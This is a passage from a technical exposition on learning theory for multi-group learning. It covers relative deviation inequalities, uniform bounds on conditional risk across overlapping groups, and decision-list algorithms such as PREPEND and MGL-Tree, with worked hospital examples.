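The ratio $a_n/b_n$ is an average loss, so it is at most 1. The error is therefore at most $2\varepsilon/P(g)$ for every group and predictor simultaneously.

Dividing the overall error bound by $P(g)$ gives a bound that is correct but loose for small groups. If $d = 20$, $n = 100{,}000$ and $P(g) = 0.01$, the result, ignoring constants, is $\sqrt{20/100{,}000}/0.01 = 1.41$, which is vacuous for a quantity between 0 and 1. The sample contains about 1,000 examples from the group, and an analyst who used only those would expect an error of $\sqrt{20/1{,}000} = 0.14$. To guarantee an error of 0.1, the bound obtained by division requires 20 million training examples, while the rate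 based on the group's own examples requires 200,000. In general, division overstates the error by a factor of $1/\sqrt{P(g)}$ and the required sample size by a factor of $1/P(g)$.

The classical theorem is loose for rare groups because it uses one $\varepsilon$ for all events, so it has to allow for events of probability one half, whose share of the sample varies most. With 100,000 examples, that share has a standard deviation of 0.0016, compared with 0.0003 for an event of probability 0.01. The numerator of the conditional risk is an average of $g(x)\,\ell(h(x), y)$, which is zero outside the group. The square of this product is at most $g(x)$, so its variance is at most $P(g)$, and its average over $n$ examples has a standard deviation of at most $\sqrt{P(g)/n}$. Dividing by $P(g)$ gives the correct rate, $1/\sqrt{nP(g)}$.

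*Learning the dependence structure of rare events* (2015) takes advantage of small variance by replacing Hoeffding's inequality with a Bernstein-type inequality, which includes a variance term. This term depends on the probability that an observation falls in at least one event in the family. The approach works well if all the events lie in one rare region, such as the extreme tail of a distribution. It is less useful for a family that mixes large and small groups, because together they may cover the whole population.

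### Scaling each deviation by the event's probability

A relative deviation inequality solves this problem by giving every event its own scale. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be a family of events, and let $P_n(A)$ be the share of the $n$ examples that fall in $A$. The shatter coefficient $S_{\mathcal{A}}(m)$ is the largest number of different subsets that events in $\mathcal{A}$ can pick out from $m$ points. It is at most $(m+1)^d$ if the family has VC dimension $d$. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, every $A \in \mathcal{A}$ satisfies

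$$P(A) - P_n(A) \le 2\sqrt{\frac{P(A)\,D}{n}}, \qquad P_n(A) - P(A) \le 2\sqrt{\frac{P_n(A)\,D}{n}}, \qquad D = \ln S_{\mathcal{A}}(2n) + \ln\frac{8}{\delta}.$$

For events with probability near 1, the permitted deviation is about $2\sqrt{D/n}$, the usual rate. For an event of probability 0.01, it is a tenth of that. The inequality is uninformative for probabilities below about $4D/n$, because the permitted shortfall is then larger than $P(A)$. An event that rare might not appear in the sample at all.

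*A uniform relative deviation inequality for VC-subgraph classes* (Portier, 2026) gives a short proof that also shows why the square root of the probability is the right scale.

1. Imagine a second sample of $n$ examples from the same distribution, called a ghost sample. The expected share of the ghost sample in $A$ is $P(A)$. A convexity argument (Jensen's inequality) then allows Portier to replace $P(A)$ with the ghost sample's actual share, so that the comparison is between two finite samples.
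2. Pair each real example with a ghost example, toss a coin for each pair, and swap the two examples if it lands heads. All the examples come from the same distribution, so the swaps change no probabilities.
3. Hold the $2n$ points fixed, and suppose that $r$ of them lie in $A$. A pair affects the difference between the samples only if exactly one of its points is in $A$. At most $r$ pairs do, and each adds $+1$ or $-1$ depending on its coin, so the sum has a standard deviation of at most $\sqrt{r}$. The denominator of the relative deviation is also proportional to $\sqrt{r}$. The ratio thus has the same scale for rare and common events.
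4. The family picks out at most $S_{\mathcal{A}}(2n)$ subsets of the $2n$ points. A sum over these subsets multiplies the failure probability by at most $S_{\mathcal{A}}(2n)$.

The union bound over subsets is legitimate here because the points are fixed and all the remaining randomness is in the coins.

The proof must treat events that contain no training examples separately, and the result is useful on its own. Portier shows that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, every such event in the family has a true probability of at most $\log_2(S_{\mathcal{A}}(2n)/\delta)/n$. With 1,000 groups, 10,000 records and $\delta = 0.05$, any group with no members in the sample makes up at most 0.14% of the population. This holds even if the analyst singled out the group because it was empty.

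The inequality dates back to Vapnik, but complete proofs are more recent. Cortes, Greenberg and Mohri (2013), in *Relative Deviation Learning Bounds and Generalization with Unbounded Loss Functions*, identified a gap in the usual argument. The argument relied on the claim that a binomial variable with $n$ trials and success probability above $1/n$ is at least its mean with probability greater than one quarter. Textbooks and papers had used this claim for years, but Cortes and colleagues knew of no rigorous proof in the machine learning literature before Greenberg and Mohri supplied one. The inequality for $P_n(A) - P(A)$ does not follow by symmetry, and they found no full published proof of the two-sided version either. The survey *Theory of classification* by Boucheron, Bousquet and Lugosi (2005), the source of the inequality for both group theorems below, states a version of one key step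 without proof. Portier's proof avoids the binomial claim.

Applied to $G$ itself, the inequality shows when $n_g$ is close to its expected value. *On the pointwise and sup-norm errors for local regression estimators* (2025) has it in a convenient form. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, every group satisfies

$$n_g \ge nP(g)\left(1 - \sqrt{\frac{4\ln(4 S_G(2n)/\delta)}{nP(g)}}\right).$$

Every group whose expected count is at least $16 \ln(4S_G(2n)/\delta)$ therefore has at least half that many examples in the sample. With the hospital's three groups and $\delta = 0.05$, the threshold is 88. The older patients at the clinic, with an expected count of 200, are guaranteed at least 134 examples. This guarantee is cautious, since the count has a standard deviation of only 14. For groups above the threshold, replacing $nP(g)$ with $n_g$ in an error bound can increase the bound by a factor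 of at most $\sqrt{2}$.

### From events to conditional probabilities

Balsubramani, Dasgupta and colleagues (2019), in *An adaptive nearest neighbor rule for classification*, used the relative inequality to bound conditional probabilities. Their classifier labels a new point by growing a ball around it until one label has a clear majority among the training points inside, and abstains if no ball has one. Each ball is a group, and the analysis needs accurate estimates in all of them. The balls around a single query point are nested, so their VC dimension is at most 1. A guarantee that holds for every query point at once must cover all balls, a family with VC dimension $k + 1$ in $k$-dimensional space.

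Their theorem covers any two families of events, one to condition on and one whose conditional probabilities are of interest. For the present purpose, the first family is $G$ and the second contains the errors of each $h \in H$. Let $d$ be at least as large as both $d_H$ and $d_G$. With zero-one loss and probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$|L_n(h \mid g) - L(h \mid g)| \le \sqrt{\frac{1000\,\big(d\ln(8n) + \ln(4/\delta)\big)}{n_g}} \quad \text{for every } h \in H \text{ and } g \in G.$$

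The denominator is $n_g$, as for a single group. An analyst can compute the bound without knowing $P(g)$, and it is tighter for groups with more examples.

The proof first combines every group $g$ and every intersection "in $g$, and $h$ is wrong" into one family. If $G$ picks out $S_G$ subsets of some points and the error events pick out $S_H$, the intersections pick out at most $S_G S_H$. The combined family therefore has a shatter coefficient of at most $2S_G S_H$, whose logarithm is only $\log 2 + \log S_G + \log S_H$. The relative inequality then applies to all these events at once, so the numerator and denominator of each conditional risk are both accurate relative to the group's probability.

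The next step is to divide the numerator by the denominator. If the group has $n_g$ examples and $h$ errs on $j$ of them, the estimation error is of order $\sqrt{jD}/n$ in the numerator and $\sqrt{n_g D}/n$ in the denominator. Dividing by $n_g/n$ cancels $n$ and leaves errors of at most about $\sqrt{D/n_g}$. If $n_g$ is less than 1,000 times the complexity term, the claimed bound exceeds 1 and holds trivially. Otherwise the denominator is well away from zero, and the constants add up to at most 30. Since $30^2 = 900$, a constant of 1,000 under the square root is enough.

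Balsubramani and colleagues point out that the estimates become meaningful once $P(g)$ is of order $d\log n/n$. The direct division needs $P(g)$ to be of order $\sqrt{d/n}$. In terms of the expected number of group members in the sample, the requirements are $d\ln n$ and $\sqrt{dn}$. Ignoring constants, for $d = 20$ they are:

| Training examples | Members needed with direct division | Members needed with the relative inequality |
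|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 447 | 184 |
| 100,000 | 1,414 | 230 |
| 1,000,000 | 4,472 | 276 |

If the amount of data grows a hundredfold, the required number of group members rises tenfold with direct division but by 50% with the relative inequality.

### Why a logarithm remains

Balsubramani and colleagues show that a bound of order $\sqrt{d\ln(1/\delta)/n_g}$, with no $\ln n$, cannot hold for all groups at once. Suppose each example consists of a number, drawn uniformly from 1 to $n$, and a colour, $+1$ or $-1$, decided by a fair coin. Group $g_i$ contains the examples with number $i$, and the event of interest is the colour $+1$, which has conditional probability one half in every group. The groups are disjoint, so their family has VC dimension 1, and the single event adds no complexity.

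If we draw $n$ examples, each number comes up once on average, but some come up several times, and a few of those get the colour $+1$ every time. With $n = 10{,}000$, we expect about ten numbers to come up exactly four times and always be $+1$. With a million, we expect about eight to come up exactly six times and always be $+1$. In general, with constant probability, some number comes up on the order of $\log n/\log\log n$ times, always with the same colour. Its empirical conditional probability is then 1 or 0, depending on the colour, so the error is one half. The proposed bound would shrink towards zero as that count grew, so it fails for large $n$. A correct bound must include an extra factor of at least order $\log n/\log\log n$ under the square root. The theorem's factor is $\log n$, which is only slightly larger.

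The groups in this example have probability $1/n$, and for larger groups the logarithm can be smaller. Computational geometers have studied the same question in the form of random samples that preserve the relative size of every set in a family. *Carnival of Samplings* gives the relevant theorem, by Li, Long and Srinivasan (*Carnival of Samplings* (2009)). For a relative error of $\rho$ on every set with probability at least $\gamma$, a sample size of order

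$$\frac{1}{\rho^2\gamma}\left(d\ln\frac{1}{\gamma} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

is enough. *Relative (p,ε)-Approximations in Geometry* (2009) shows that the guarantee in that theorem is equivalent to one with relative accuracy for large sets and absolute accuracy of about $\rho\gamma$ for smaller ones. If the family contains the groups and the errors inside them, the empirical conditional risk is then within about $2\rho$ of the truth for every group of probability at least $\gamma$. The $\ln n$ has become $\ln(1/\gamma)$.

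For $d = 20$, $\gamma = 0.01$ and $\rho = 0.1$, the leading term is about 920,000 examples. The earlier figure of 200,000 left out the logarithm. An ordinary uniform bound with error $\rho\gamma$ also gives relative accuracy, as *Epsilon-approximations and epsilon-nets* (2017) notes before improving on it, but it needs a sample of order $d/(\rho^2\gamma^2)$. That is 20 million here, the same as for direct division.

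Some dependence on $\ln(1/\gamma)$ is unavoidable, because the VC dimension does not depend on the number of disjoint groups once there are at least two. A hundred disjoint groups of probability 0.01 have VC dimension 1, just as two disjoint groups do. But the largest estimation error grows with the number of groups, from typically about 2.7 standard deviations among 100 independent errors to about 4 among 10,000.

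### General losses and small empirical risk

Tosh and Hsu extended the theorem from zero-one loss to any loss between 0 and 1, with smaller constants and an additional bound that improves when the empirical risk is low. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the gap between the empirical and the true conditional risk is, for every $h \in H$ and $g \in G$, at most the smaller of

$$9\sqrt{\frac{D}{n_g}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{16D}{n_g} + 7\sqrt{\frac{L_n(h \mid g)\,D}{n_g}},$$

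where

$$D = 2\ln\big(S_{\ell,H}(2n)\,S_G(2n)\big) + \ln\frac{8}{\delta}.$$

Here $S_{\ell,H}$ is the shatter coefficient of the events "the loss of $h$ exceeds $t$", for all $h \in H$ and all thresholds $t$. With zero-one loss, these are the events "$h$ is wrong". Pseudo-dimension extends VC dimension to real-valued functions. If $d$ bounds both $d_G$ and the pseudo-dimension of the losses, the error is of order $\sqrt{(d\log n + \log(1/\delta))/n_g}$.

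The second expression combines the agnostic and realizable rates. If $h$ makes no errors on the group's training examples, it reduces to $16D/n_g$. Whenever $9\sqrt{D/n_g}$ is below 1, the second expression is smaller than the first for any empirical risk, so the first is useful mainly because it is simpler.

The derivation begins by reducing losses to events. The mean of a variable between 0 and 1 is the integral over $t$ of the probability that it exceeds $t$. Write $p(t)$ for the true probability that the loss exceeds $t$, and $p_n(t)$ for its empirical version. If the relative inequality holds at every threshold, then

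$$\int_0^1 \big(p(t) - p_n(t)\big)\,dt \le 2\sqrt{\frac{D}{n}}\int_0^1\sqrt{p(t)}\,dt \le 2\sqrt{\frac{D}{n}}\sqrt{\int_0^1 p(t)\,dt}.$$

The last step uses Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a square root is at most the square root of the average. The relative inequality therefore holds for mean losses as well as for probabilities, with the same constant. For functions between 0 and 1, Portier instead treats each value as the probability that a uniform random number falls below it, and the resulting inequality has a small additive term.

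Tosh and Hsu apply the result to two kinds of functions: the groups $g(x)$ and the products $g(x)\,\ell(h(x), y)$. A product exceeds a threshold $t \ge 0$ exactly when the example is in $g$ and its loss exceeds $t$, so the number of subsets again multiplies. Let $f$ be any of these functions, with true mean $Pf$ and empirical mean $P_n f$. The relative inequality bounds $Pf$ in terms of $\sqrt{Pf}$, which is unknown. Solving the quadratic inequality in $\sqrt{Pf}$ gives bounds that use only the data:

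$$P_n f - 2\sqrt{\frac{P_n f\,D}{n}} \;\le\; Pf \;\le\; P_n f + 2\sqrt{\frac{P_n f\,D}{n}} + \frac{4D}{n}.$$

What remains is the ratio. Let $q = \sqrt{D/n_g}$ and write $\hat L$ for $L_n(h \mid g)$. Take the upper bound for the numerator and the lower bound for the denominator, and divide both by $n_g/n$:

$$L(h \mid g) \le \frac{\hat L + 2q\sqrt{\hat L} + 4q^2}{1 - 2q}.$$

If $q \ge 1/4$, both expressions in the theorem are at least 1 and there is nothing to prove. If $q < 1/4$, then $1/(1 - 2q) \le 1 + 4q$, and multiplying out gives

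$$L(h \mid g) - \hat L \le 2q\sqrt{\hat L} + 4q^2 + 4q\hat L + 8q^2\sqrt{\hat L} + 16q^3.$$

Since $\hat L$ is at most 1, it is no larger than $\sqrt{\hat L}$, so the two terms in $q$ add up to at most $6q\sqrt{\hat L}$. The other three terms are at most $4q^2$, $8q^2$ and $4q^2$, which total $16q^2$. This proves slightly more than the second expression requires. For the first, we can assume $q < 1/9$, since otherwise $9q$ is at least 1. The right side is then at most $6q + 12q^2 + 16q^3$, which is below $8q$. The lower bound on $L(h \mid g)$ follows in the same way, with smaller constants.

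### How large the constants are

With 1,000 predictors, 1,000 groups, zero-one loss, $\delta = 0.05$ and a group with 10,000 training examples, $D = 2\ln(10^6) + \ln 160 = 32.7$. Both classes are finite, so the union bound also applies and can be compared directly. For a predictor with no errors on the group's examples, the union bound sharpens to $\ln(|H||G|/\delta)/n_g$, because a predictor with conditional risk $p$ makes no errors on $n_g$ examples with probability at most $e^{-pn_g}$.

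| Empirical risk on the group | Bound from Tosh and Hsu | Union bound |
|---|---|---|
| Any value, simple formula | 0.51 | 0.030 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.030 |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.030 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.002 |

Even with 10,000 examples from one subgroup, the simple formula allows an error of 0.51. Reducing this to 0.1 would take about 265,000 examples from the group, compared with 875 under the union bound. The theorem has the right dependence on $n_g$, but the union bound is the better choice for a finite list of predictors and groups.

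Some of the excess is easy to remove. The factor of 2 in front of the logarithm in $D$ is a convenience, and counting the groups and pairs directly replaces 27.6 with $\ln(1{,}001{,}000)$, or 13.8, which lowers 0.51 to 0.39. Portier's inequality has leading factors of 3/2 and 1 where the older one had 4 on each side, but these are inside the logarithm and lower the figure by only about another 0.01. The ratio causes a larger loss, because the proof allows for a numerator that is too low and a denominator that is too high at the same time. These deviations usually have the same sign, since a sample with too many members of a group also tends to contain too many of the model's errors on that group.

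The figures are worse for infinite classes. The hospital's weighted sums have VC dimension 10, and with 10,000 records and three groups, $D$ is about 179. The simple formula then exceeds 1 even for the whole population. The constant in the theorem of Balsubramani and colleagues is even larger. With $d = 20$ and a group of probability 0.01, an accuracy of 0.1 would require about five billion records. In their experiments, they replaced the theoretical margin with $A/\sqrt{k}$, where $k$ is the number of neighbours in the ball, and tried values of $A$ such as 1, 3 and 9. The theorem's constants would imply a value above 100.

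The hospital would therefore get a better numerical guarantee on a finished model by testing it on held-out records. With three groups, the 200 fresh records from older patients at the clinic give a margin of 0.109, however complex $H$ is. The uniform theorems are needed instead to analyse a learning algorithm that uses the same data to search through $H$ and $G$. They imply, for example, that ERM on one group's examples returns a predictor whose excess conditional risk on that group is at most twice the uniform error. This yields a separate predictor for each group, but the multi-group objective requires one predictor for all groups. Tosh and Hsu ask whether a single predictor can be learned as accurately as the conditional risks can be estimated.

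## Why one predictor from the class may not suffice, and how decision lists help

With accurate estimates of every $L(h \mid g)$, we can find the best predictor in $H$ for each group. But if a patient belongs to two groups with different best predictors, these estimates don't determine which one to use.

### Two groups that disagree where they overlap

Ardeshir and colleagues give an example with two overlapping groups, $g_1$ and $g_2$, that together cover the population. Labels are $+1$ or $-1$, and $H$ contains only two predictors, "always $+1$" and "always $-1$".

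| Region | Probability | Chance of label $+1$ | Error of "always $+1$" | Error of "always $-1$" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only in $g_1$ | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| In both groups | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Only in $g_2$ | 1/3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each group consists of two equally likely regions, so a predictor's conditional risk on the group is the average of its error rates in those regions.

| Predictor | Risk on $g_1$ | Risk on $g_2$ | Overall risk |
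|---|---|---|---|
| Always $+1$ | 5/12 | 2/3 | 11/18 |
| Always $-1$ | 7/12 | 1/3 | 7/18 |
| $+1$ on $g_1$, $-1$ elsewhere | 5/12 | 1/6 | 5/18 |
| $-1$ on $g_2$, $+1$ elsewhere | 7/12 | 1/3 | 7/18 |

The lowest conditional risk in $H$ is 5/12 on $g_1$ and 1/3 on $g_2$. "Always $+1$" has an excess of 1/3 on $g_2$, and "always $-1$" has an excess of 1/6 on $g_1$. If we choose between them at random, picking "always $+1$" with probability $p$, the excess is $(1-p)/6$ on $g_1$ and $p/3$ on $g_2$. The larger of the two is smallest at $p = 1/3$, where the excess is still 1/9 on both groups. These are true risks, not estimates, so more data would not reduce the excess.

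The rule "$+1$ on $g_1$, $-1$ elsewhere" lies outside $H$ and has no excess error on either group. On $g_2$ its error is half the benchmark, because $-1$ is the better constant for $g_2$ only due to the region outside $g_1$, and $+1$ is better in the overlap. If the rule instead predicts $-1$ on all of $g_2$ and $+1$ on the rest of $g_1$, the error on $g_1$ rises to 7/12. Combining the two groups' best predictors therefore works here only when $g_1$ is checked first.

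Another approach is to divide the population into cells of inputs that belong to exactly the same groups, and to run ERM in each cell. With unlimited data this solves the multi-group problem, because the result is at least as good as any member of $H$ in every cell and therefore on every group. But ten overlapping groups can create 1,024 cells, which leaves fewer than ten of the hospital's 10,000 records per cell on average. Sun and colleagues prove a lower bound showing that the method performs poorly when there are many groups.

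### Building a decision list

The rule "$+1$ on $g_1$, $-1$ elsewhere" is a short decision list. In general, a decision list contains pairs $(g_T, h_T), \ldots, (g_1, h_1)$ and a default predictor $h_0$. For each $x$, we use the predictor paired with the first group in the list that contains $x$, or $h_0$ if no group does.

Tosh and Hsu build the list with an algorithm called PREPEND:

1. Choose a tolerance $\varepsilon_n(g)$ for each group. Run ERM on all the training data to obtain $h_0$, which is the initial list $f_0$.
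2. Given the current list $f_t$, search all groups $g$ in $G$ and predictors $h$ in $H$ for the pair with the largest value of $L_n(f_t \mid g) - L_n(h \mid g) - \varepsilon_n(g)$.
3. If this value is at least zero, put $(g, h)$ at the front of the list to form $f_{t+1}$, and go back to step 2.
4. Otherwise, stop and return $f_t$.

When PREPEND stops, no member of $H$ beats the list by $\varepsilon_n(g)$ or more on the training examples of any group.

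Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth (2022), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties*, independently proposed an equivalent update, called LISTUPDATE. In a bias bounty, outsiders earn rewards for finding groups on which an existing model does badly. Each submission must include a group and a predictor that does better on it than the existing model. This rules out groups that are simply hard to predict, such as photographs of covered faces in face recognition.

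In the example with three regions, PREPEND needs only one update if the tolerance is below 1/6 and the sample is large enough. ERM on the whole population selects "always $-1$". On $g_1$, "always $+1$" is better by 1/6, so PREPEND adds the pair ($g_1$, "always $+1$") to the front of the list and obtains "$+1$ on $g_1$, $-1$ elsewhere".

The algorithm has to stop eventually, because every update lowers the overall empirical risk. The new list agrees with $h$ inside $g$ and with the old list outside it, so

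$$L_n(f_t) - L_n(f_{t+1}) = \frac{n_g}{n}\big[L_n(f_t \mid g) - L_n(h \mid g)\big] \ge \frac{n_g}{n}\,\varepsilon_n(g).$$

In the example, an improvement of 1/6 on a group of probability 2/3 lowers the overall risk by 1/9, from 7/18 to 5/18. If the right side is at least $\varepsilon_0$ for every group, the number of updates is at most $L_n(h_0)/\varepsilon_0$, because the risk starts at $L_n(h_0)$ and cannot fall below zero. With a common tolerance $\varepsilon$ and groups that each hold at least a share $\gamma$ of the sample, the limit is at most $1/(\gamma\varepsilon)$. Small groups allow more updates because an improvement on one lowers the overall risk by less. If the initial risk is 0.05, the tolerance 0.02 and the smallest share 0.02, the limit is 125 updates.

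The equation also shows that an update never reduces overall accuracy to improve accuracy on a group. For example, the best rule in $H$ for the clinic's older patients makes 36 fewer errors on them than the hospital's model. Putting this group and its rule in front of the model reduces total errors among 10,000 patients from 500 to 464. The error rate falls to 0.058 for all older patients and to 0.064 for all patients at the clinic. These rates are below the lowest conditional risks in $H$ for the two groups, 0.06 and 0.07, so a single update removes the excess on all three groups.

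### When one update undoes another

Although the overall risk always falls, an update can raise the error on some other group. Suppose the hospital monitors older patients and the clinic but not their intersection, uses its existing model as the default, and sets the tolerance at 0.005. Let the "clinic rule" and the "age rule" be the best members of $H$ for the clinic and for older patients. The list might then develop as follows, with errors per 10,000 patients:

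| List, from the front | Older patients (3,000) | Clinic (1,000) | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model | 210 | 100 | 500 |
| Clinic rule, existing model | 210 | 70 | 470 |
| Age rule, clinic rule, existing model | 180 | 90 | 440 |
| Clinic rule, age rule, clinic rule, existing model | 160 | 70 | 420 |

The age rule now applies to the older patients at the clinic. It makes more errors on them than the clinic rule did, so the clinic loses two thirds of its improvement. In the next round, PREPEND detects this and adds a second copy of the clinic rule to the front of the list. Both groups then meet their benchmarks of 180 and 70 errors. The original copy no longer has any effect, because the new one handles every patient at the clinic.

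In a bias bounty, a reversal like the one in the third row would undo a repair the organisation had already accepted. Globus-Harris and colleagues therefore check after each update whether an earlier version of the list did better on a group already in the list. If so, they add a pair containing that group and the earlier version, stored as a pointer to a position further down the list. With high probability, the error on each repaired group then stays within $\varepsilon/P(g)$ of the lowest error any earlier version reached on it.

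### Finding the next pair

The joint search over groups and predictors is the part of PREPEND that takes the most computation. Globus-Harris and colleagues convert it into a classification problem with three possible answers: 0, 1 and "defer". Deferring leaves the case to the current list and scores zero. A right answer where the list is wrong earns one point, and a wrong answer where the list is right loses one. The cases on which the highest-scoring classifier does not defer form the group, and its answers on them form the predictor.

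They also describe a method that needs only ordinary binary classifiers. It alternates between finding the best predictor for the current group and the best group for the current predictor. It can get stuck at a pair that neither step can improve, even when a better pair exists.

Okoroafor proves that, for some classes, weighted ERM over $G$ alone and over $H$ alone takes linear time, but the joint search can encode the maximum-cut problem. That problem is to divide the nodes of a graph into two sets with as many connections between them as possible, and it is NP-hard. Therefore, unless P = NP, no efficient general method can build the exact joint search from separate searches over $G$ and $H$. A multi-group learner that avoids the joint search might still exist.

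### The cube-root rate

So far the guarantee concerns the training data. To extend it to new cases, we need uniform convergence over every list that PREPEND might return. There are at most $|H|^{T+1}|G|^T$ lists of length $T$, so the complexity term grows from $\ln(|G||H|)$ to about $T\ln(|G||H|)$. Without constants and the $\delta$ term, the estimation error on a group is

$$\sqrt{\frac{T\ln(|G||H|)}{n_g}}.$$

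A stricter tolerance permits a longer list, and a longer list is harder to estimate. The best tolerance makes the two errors equal. Substituting $T = 1/(\gamma\varepsilon)$ and $n_g = \gamma n$ for the smallest group, and setting the estimation error to $\varepsilon$, gives

$$\varepsilon^2 = \frac{\ln(|G||H|)}{\gamma\varepsilon \cdot \gamma n}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n = \frac{\ln(|G||H|)}{\varepsilon^3\gamma^2}.$$

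If PREPEND's output were as easy to estimate as a member of $H$, the requirement would be about $\ln(|G||H|)/(\varepsilon^2\gamma)$. The extra factor of $1/(\gamma\varepsilon)$ is the maximum length of the list.

The formal theorem of Tosh and Hsu applies when $G$ and $H$ are finite and PREPEND runs on the groups that hold at least a share $\gamma$ of the sample. With a suitable choice of tolerances and probability at least $1 - \delta$, the resulting list satisfies

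$$L(f \mid g) \le \min_{h \in H} L(h \mid g) + 22\left(\frac{\ln(8|G||H|/\delta)}{\gamma n_g}\right)^{1/3} \quad \text{for every such group.}$$

For infinite classes, $d\ln(16n/\delta)$ replaces the logarithm, where $d$ bounds both $d_G$ and the pseudo-dimension of the losses, and the constant becomes 28. Halving the error takes eight times as much data under the cube-root rate, compared with four times under a square-root rate.

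With 1,000 groups, 1,000 predictors, $\gamma = 0.02$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formula without constants gives about 35 million records, and the square-root rate would give 69,000. With the theorem's constants and $\delta = 0.05$, the requirement is about two trillion records.

PREPEND needs a smaller sample if some member of $H$ already has a low overall risk, because it then has less risk to remove and the list is shorter. The sample size required by the proof is proportional to the lowest empirical risk in $H$, so it is 20 times smaller when that risk is 0.05 than when it is 1.

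The rate also improves when there are few groups. An entry stops mattering once its group appears again nearer the front, as with the first copy of the clinic rule, so at most $|G|$ entries have any effect. The error is then of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{|G|\ln(|G||H|) + \ln(1/\delta)}{n_g}},$$

which is the square-root rate with an extra factor of about $\sqrt{|G|}$. For three groups that factor is only 1.7, but for 1,000 groups it is 32.

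Globus-Harris and colleagues avoid counting lists by using a fresh batch of data in each round, so that the current list is independent of the data used to test it. There are at most $2/\varepsilon$ rounds, and each needs about $(d_G + d_H)/\varepsilon^2$ examples, so the total is of order $(d_G + d_H)/\varepsilon^3$ for a mass-weighted excess of $\varepsilon$. To guarantee a conditional excess of $\varepsilon$ on groups of probability $\gamma$, we replace $\varepsilon$ with $\gamma\varepsilon$, which makes the denominator $\gamma^3\varepsilon^3$. The resulting sample requirement is larger than PREPEND's by a factor of $1/\gamma$, because the analysis uses the same margin of error for large and small groups.

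In a public bounty, the submitted groups and predictors can be arbitrarily complex, with no bound on their VC dimension. The organisation can test submissions on a holdout set and reveal only whether it accepts each one. It accepts at most $2/\varepsilon$ of them, so $U$ submissions can produce at most about $U^{2/\varepsilon}$ different sequences of responses. A union bound over these sequences shows that $65\ln(2U/\delta)/\varepsilon^3$ holdout examples are enough. With $\delta = 0.05$, going from a thousand submissions to a million raises the number of examples needed by about 65%.

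### Simpler combinations that fail

A decision list amounts to a ranking of pairs $(g, h)$. It would be simpler to give each pair a score based on the group's probability and the predictor's conditional risk on the group, and then sort the pairs by score. Tosh and Hsu show that no such score works in general. Their counterexample has three equally likely inputs, the groups $g_1 = \{x_0, x_1\}$ and $g_2 = \{x_0, x_2\}$, three possible labels, and two predictors, "always 1" and "always 2". The labels follow one of two distributions:

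| Input | Labels in scenario A | Labels in scenario B |
|---|---|---|
| $x_0$ (both groups) | 1 (25%) or 3 (75%) | 2 (25%) or 3 (75%) |
| $x_1$ (only $g_1$) | 1 (75%) or 2 (25%) | 1 (100%) |
| $x_2$ (only $g_2$) | 2 (100%) | 1 (25%) or 2 (75%) |

In both scenarios, "always 1" has a conditional risk of 1/2 on $g_1$ and 7/8 on $g_2$, and "always 2" has 7/8 on $g_1$ and 1/2 on $g_2$. The group probabilities are also the same, so any score of this kind produces the same ranking in both. But the list has to use "always 1" for $x_0$ in scenario A and "always 2" in scenario B. Since it uses the same predictor for $x_0$ in both, its excess on some group is at least 1/8 in one of the scenarios.

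PREPEND succeeds in both scenarios because it measures the current list's risk on each group, which depends on how the list performs in the overlap. In scenario A it starts with "always 2", which has the lower overall risk, and then puts "always 1" in front for $g_1$. The final risks are 1/2 on $g_1$ and 3/8 on $g_2$. In scenario B the two predictors swap roles.

Majority voting is another natural idea: assign a member of $H$ to each group, and let all the groups that contain $x$ vote on its label. This works in the group-realizable setting but can fail in the agnostic one. In a second counterexample from Tosh and Hsu, $H$ again contains "always $+1$" and "always $-1$", and three groups share the input $x_0$:

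| Input | Probability | Label | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_0$ | 3/24 | $+1$ | $g_1$, $g_2$, $g_3$ |
| $x_1$ | 7/24 | $-1$ | $g_1$ |
| $x_2$ | 7/24 | $-1$ | $g_2$ |
| $x_3$ | 7/24 | $+1$ | $g_3$ |

The best constant is $-1$ for $g_1$ and $g_2$, with an error of 0.3, and $+1$ for $g_3$, with no error. If each group votes for its best constant, $-1$ wins at $x_0$ by two votes to one, and the error on $g_3$ is 0.3 instead of zero. Changing the vote of $g_1$ to $+1$ corrects the prediction at $x_0$. But only $g_1$ votes on $x_1$, so the prediction there is now wrong and the error on $g_1$ is 0.7. The same happens with $g_2$ by symmetry, so every assignment leaves an excess error of at least 0.3 on some group. The decision list "$+1$ on $g_3$, $-1$ elsewhere" makes no errors.

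### A better rate for nested groups

Tosh and Hsu left open whether an algorithm as simple as PREPEND could reach the square-root rate. *Multi-group Learning for Hierarchical Groups* (Deng and Hsu, 2024) gives such an algorithm for hierarchical families, in which any two groups are either disjoint or nested. For example, dividing a population by race, then each race by sex, and then each of those groups by age produces a hierarchical family. The groups form a tree with the whole population at the root and the smallest groups as leaves.

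Their algorithm, MGL-Tree, assigns the root the ERM predictor for all the data. It then visits the other groups level by level, from larger to smaller. For each group, it runs ERM on the group's own training examples and compares the result with the parent's predictor. If the new predictor is better by at least a tolerance $\varepsilon_n(g)$, the algorithm assigns it to the group. Otherwise, the group gets its parent's predictor. To make a prediction for $x$, the tree uses the predictor of the smallest group that contains $x$.

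The rate improves because MGL-Tree reaches each group before any of its subgroups. When it reaches a group, the tree still uses a single member of $H$, inherited from some larger group, for everyone in that group. The proof therefore needs uniform convergence only over $H$ and does not have to count the possible trees.

Let $U(g)$ be the uniform estimation error for members of $H$ on $g$, and set the tolerance to $2U(g)$. If the inherited predictor remains in use on $g$, its empirical risk there is within $2U(g)$ of the lowest in $H$. Converting both empirical risks to true risks adds at most $2U(g)$, so the excess conditional risk is at most $4U(g)$. If the ERM predictor for $g$ replaces it, the excess is at most $2U(g)$.

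It remains to check that later updates do no damage. Suppose a subgroup $g'$ replaces its inherited predictor $h$ with its own predictor $\hat h$. Then

$$L(\hat h \mid g') \le L_n(\hat h \mid g') + U(g') \le L_n(h \mid g') - U(g') \le L(h \mid g').$$

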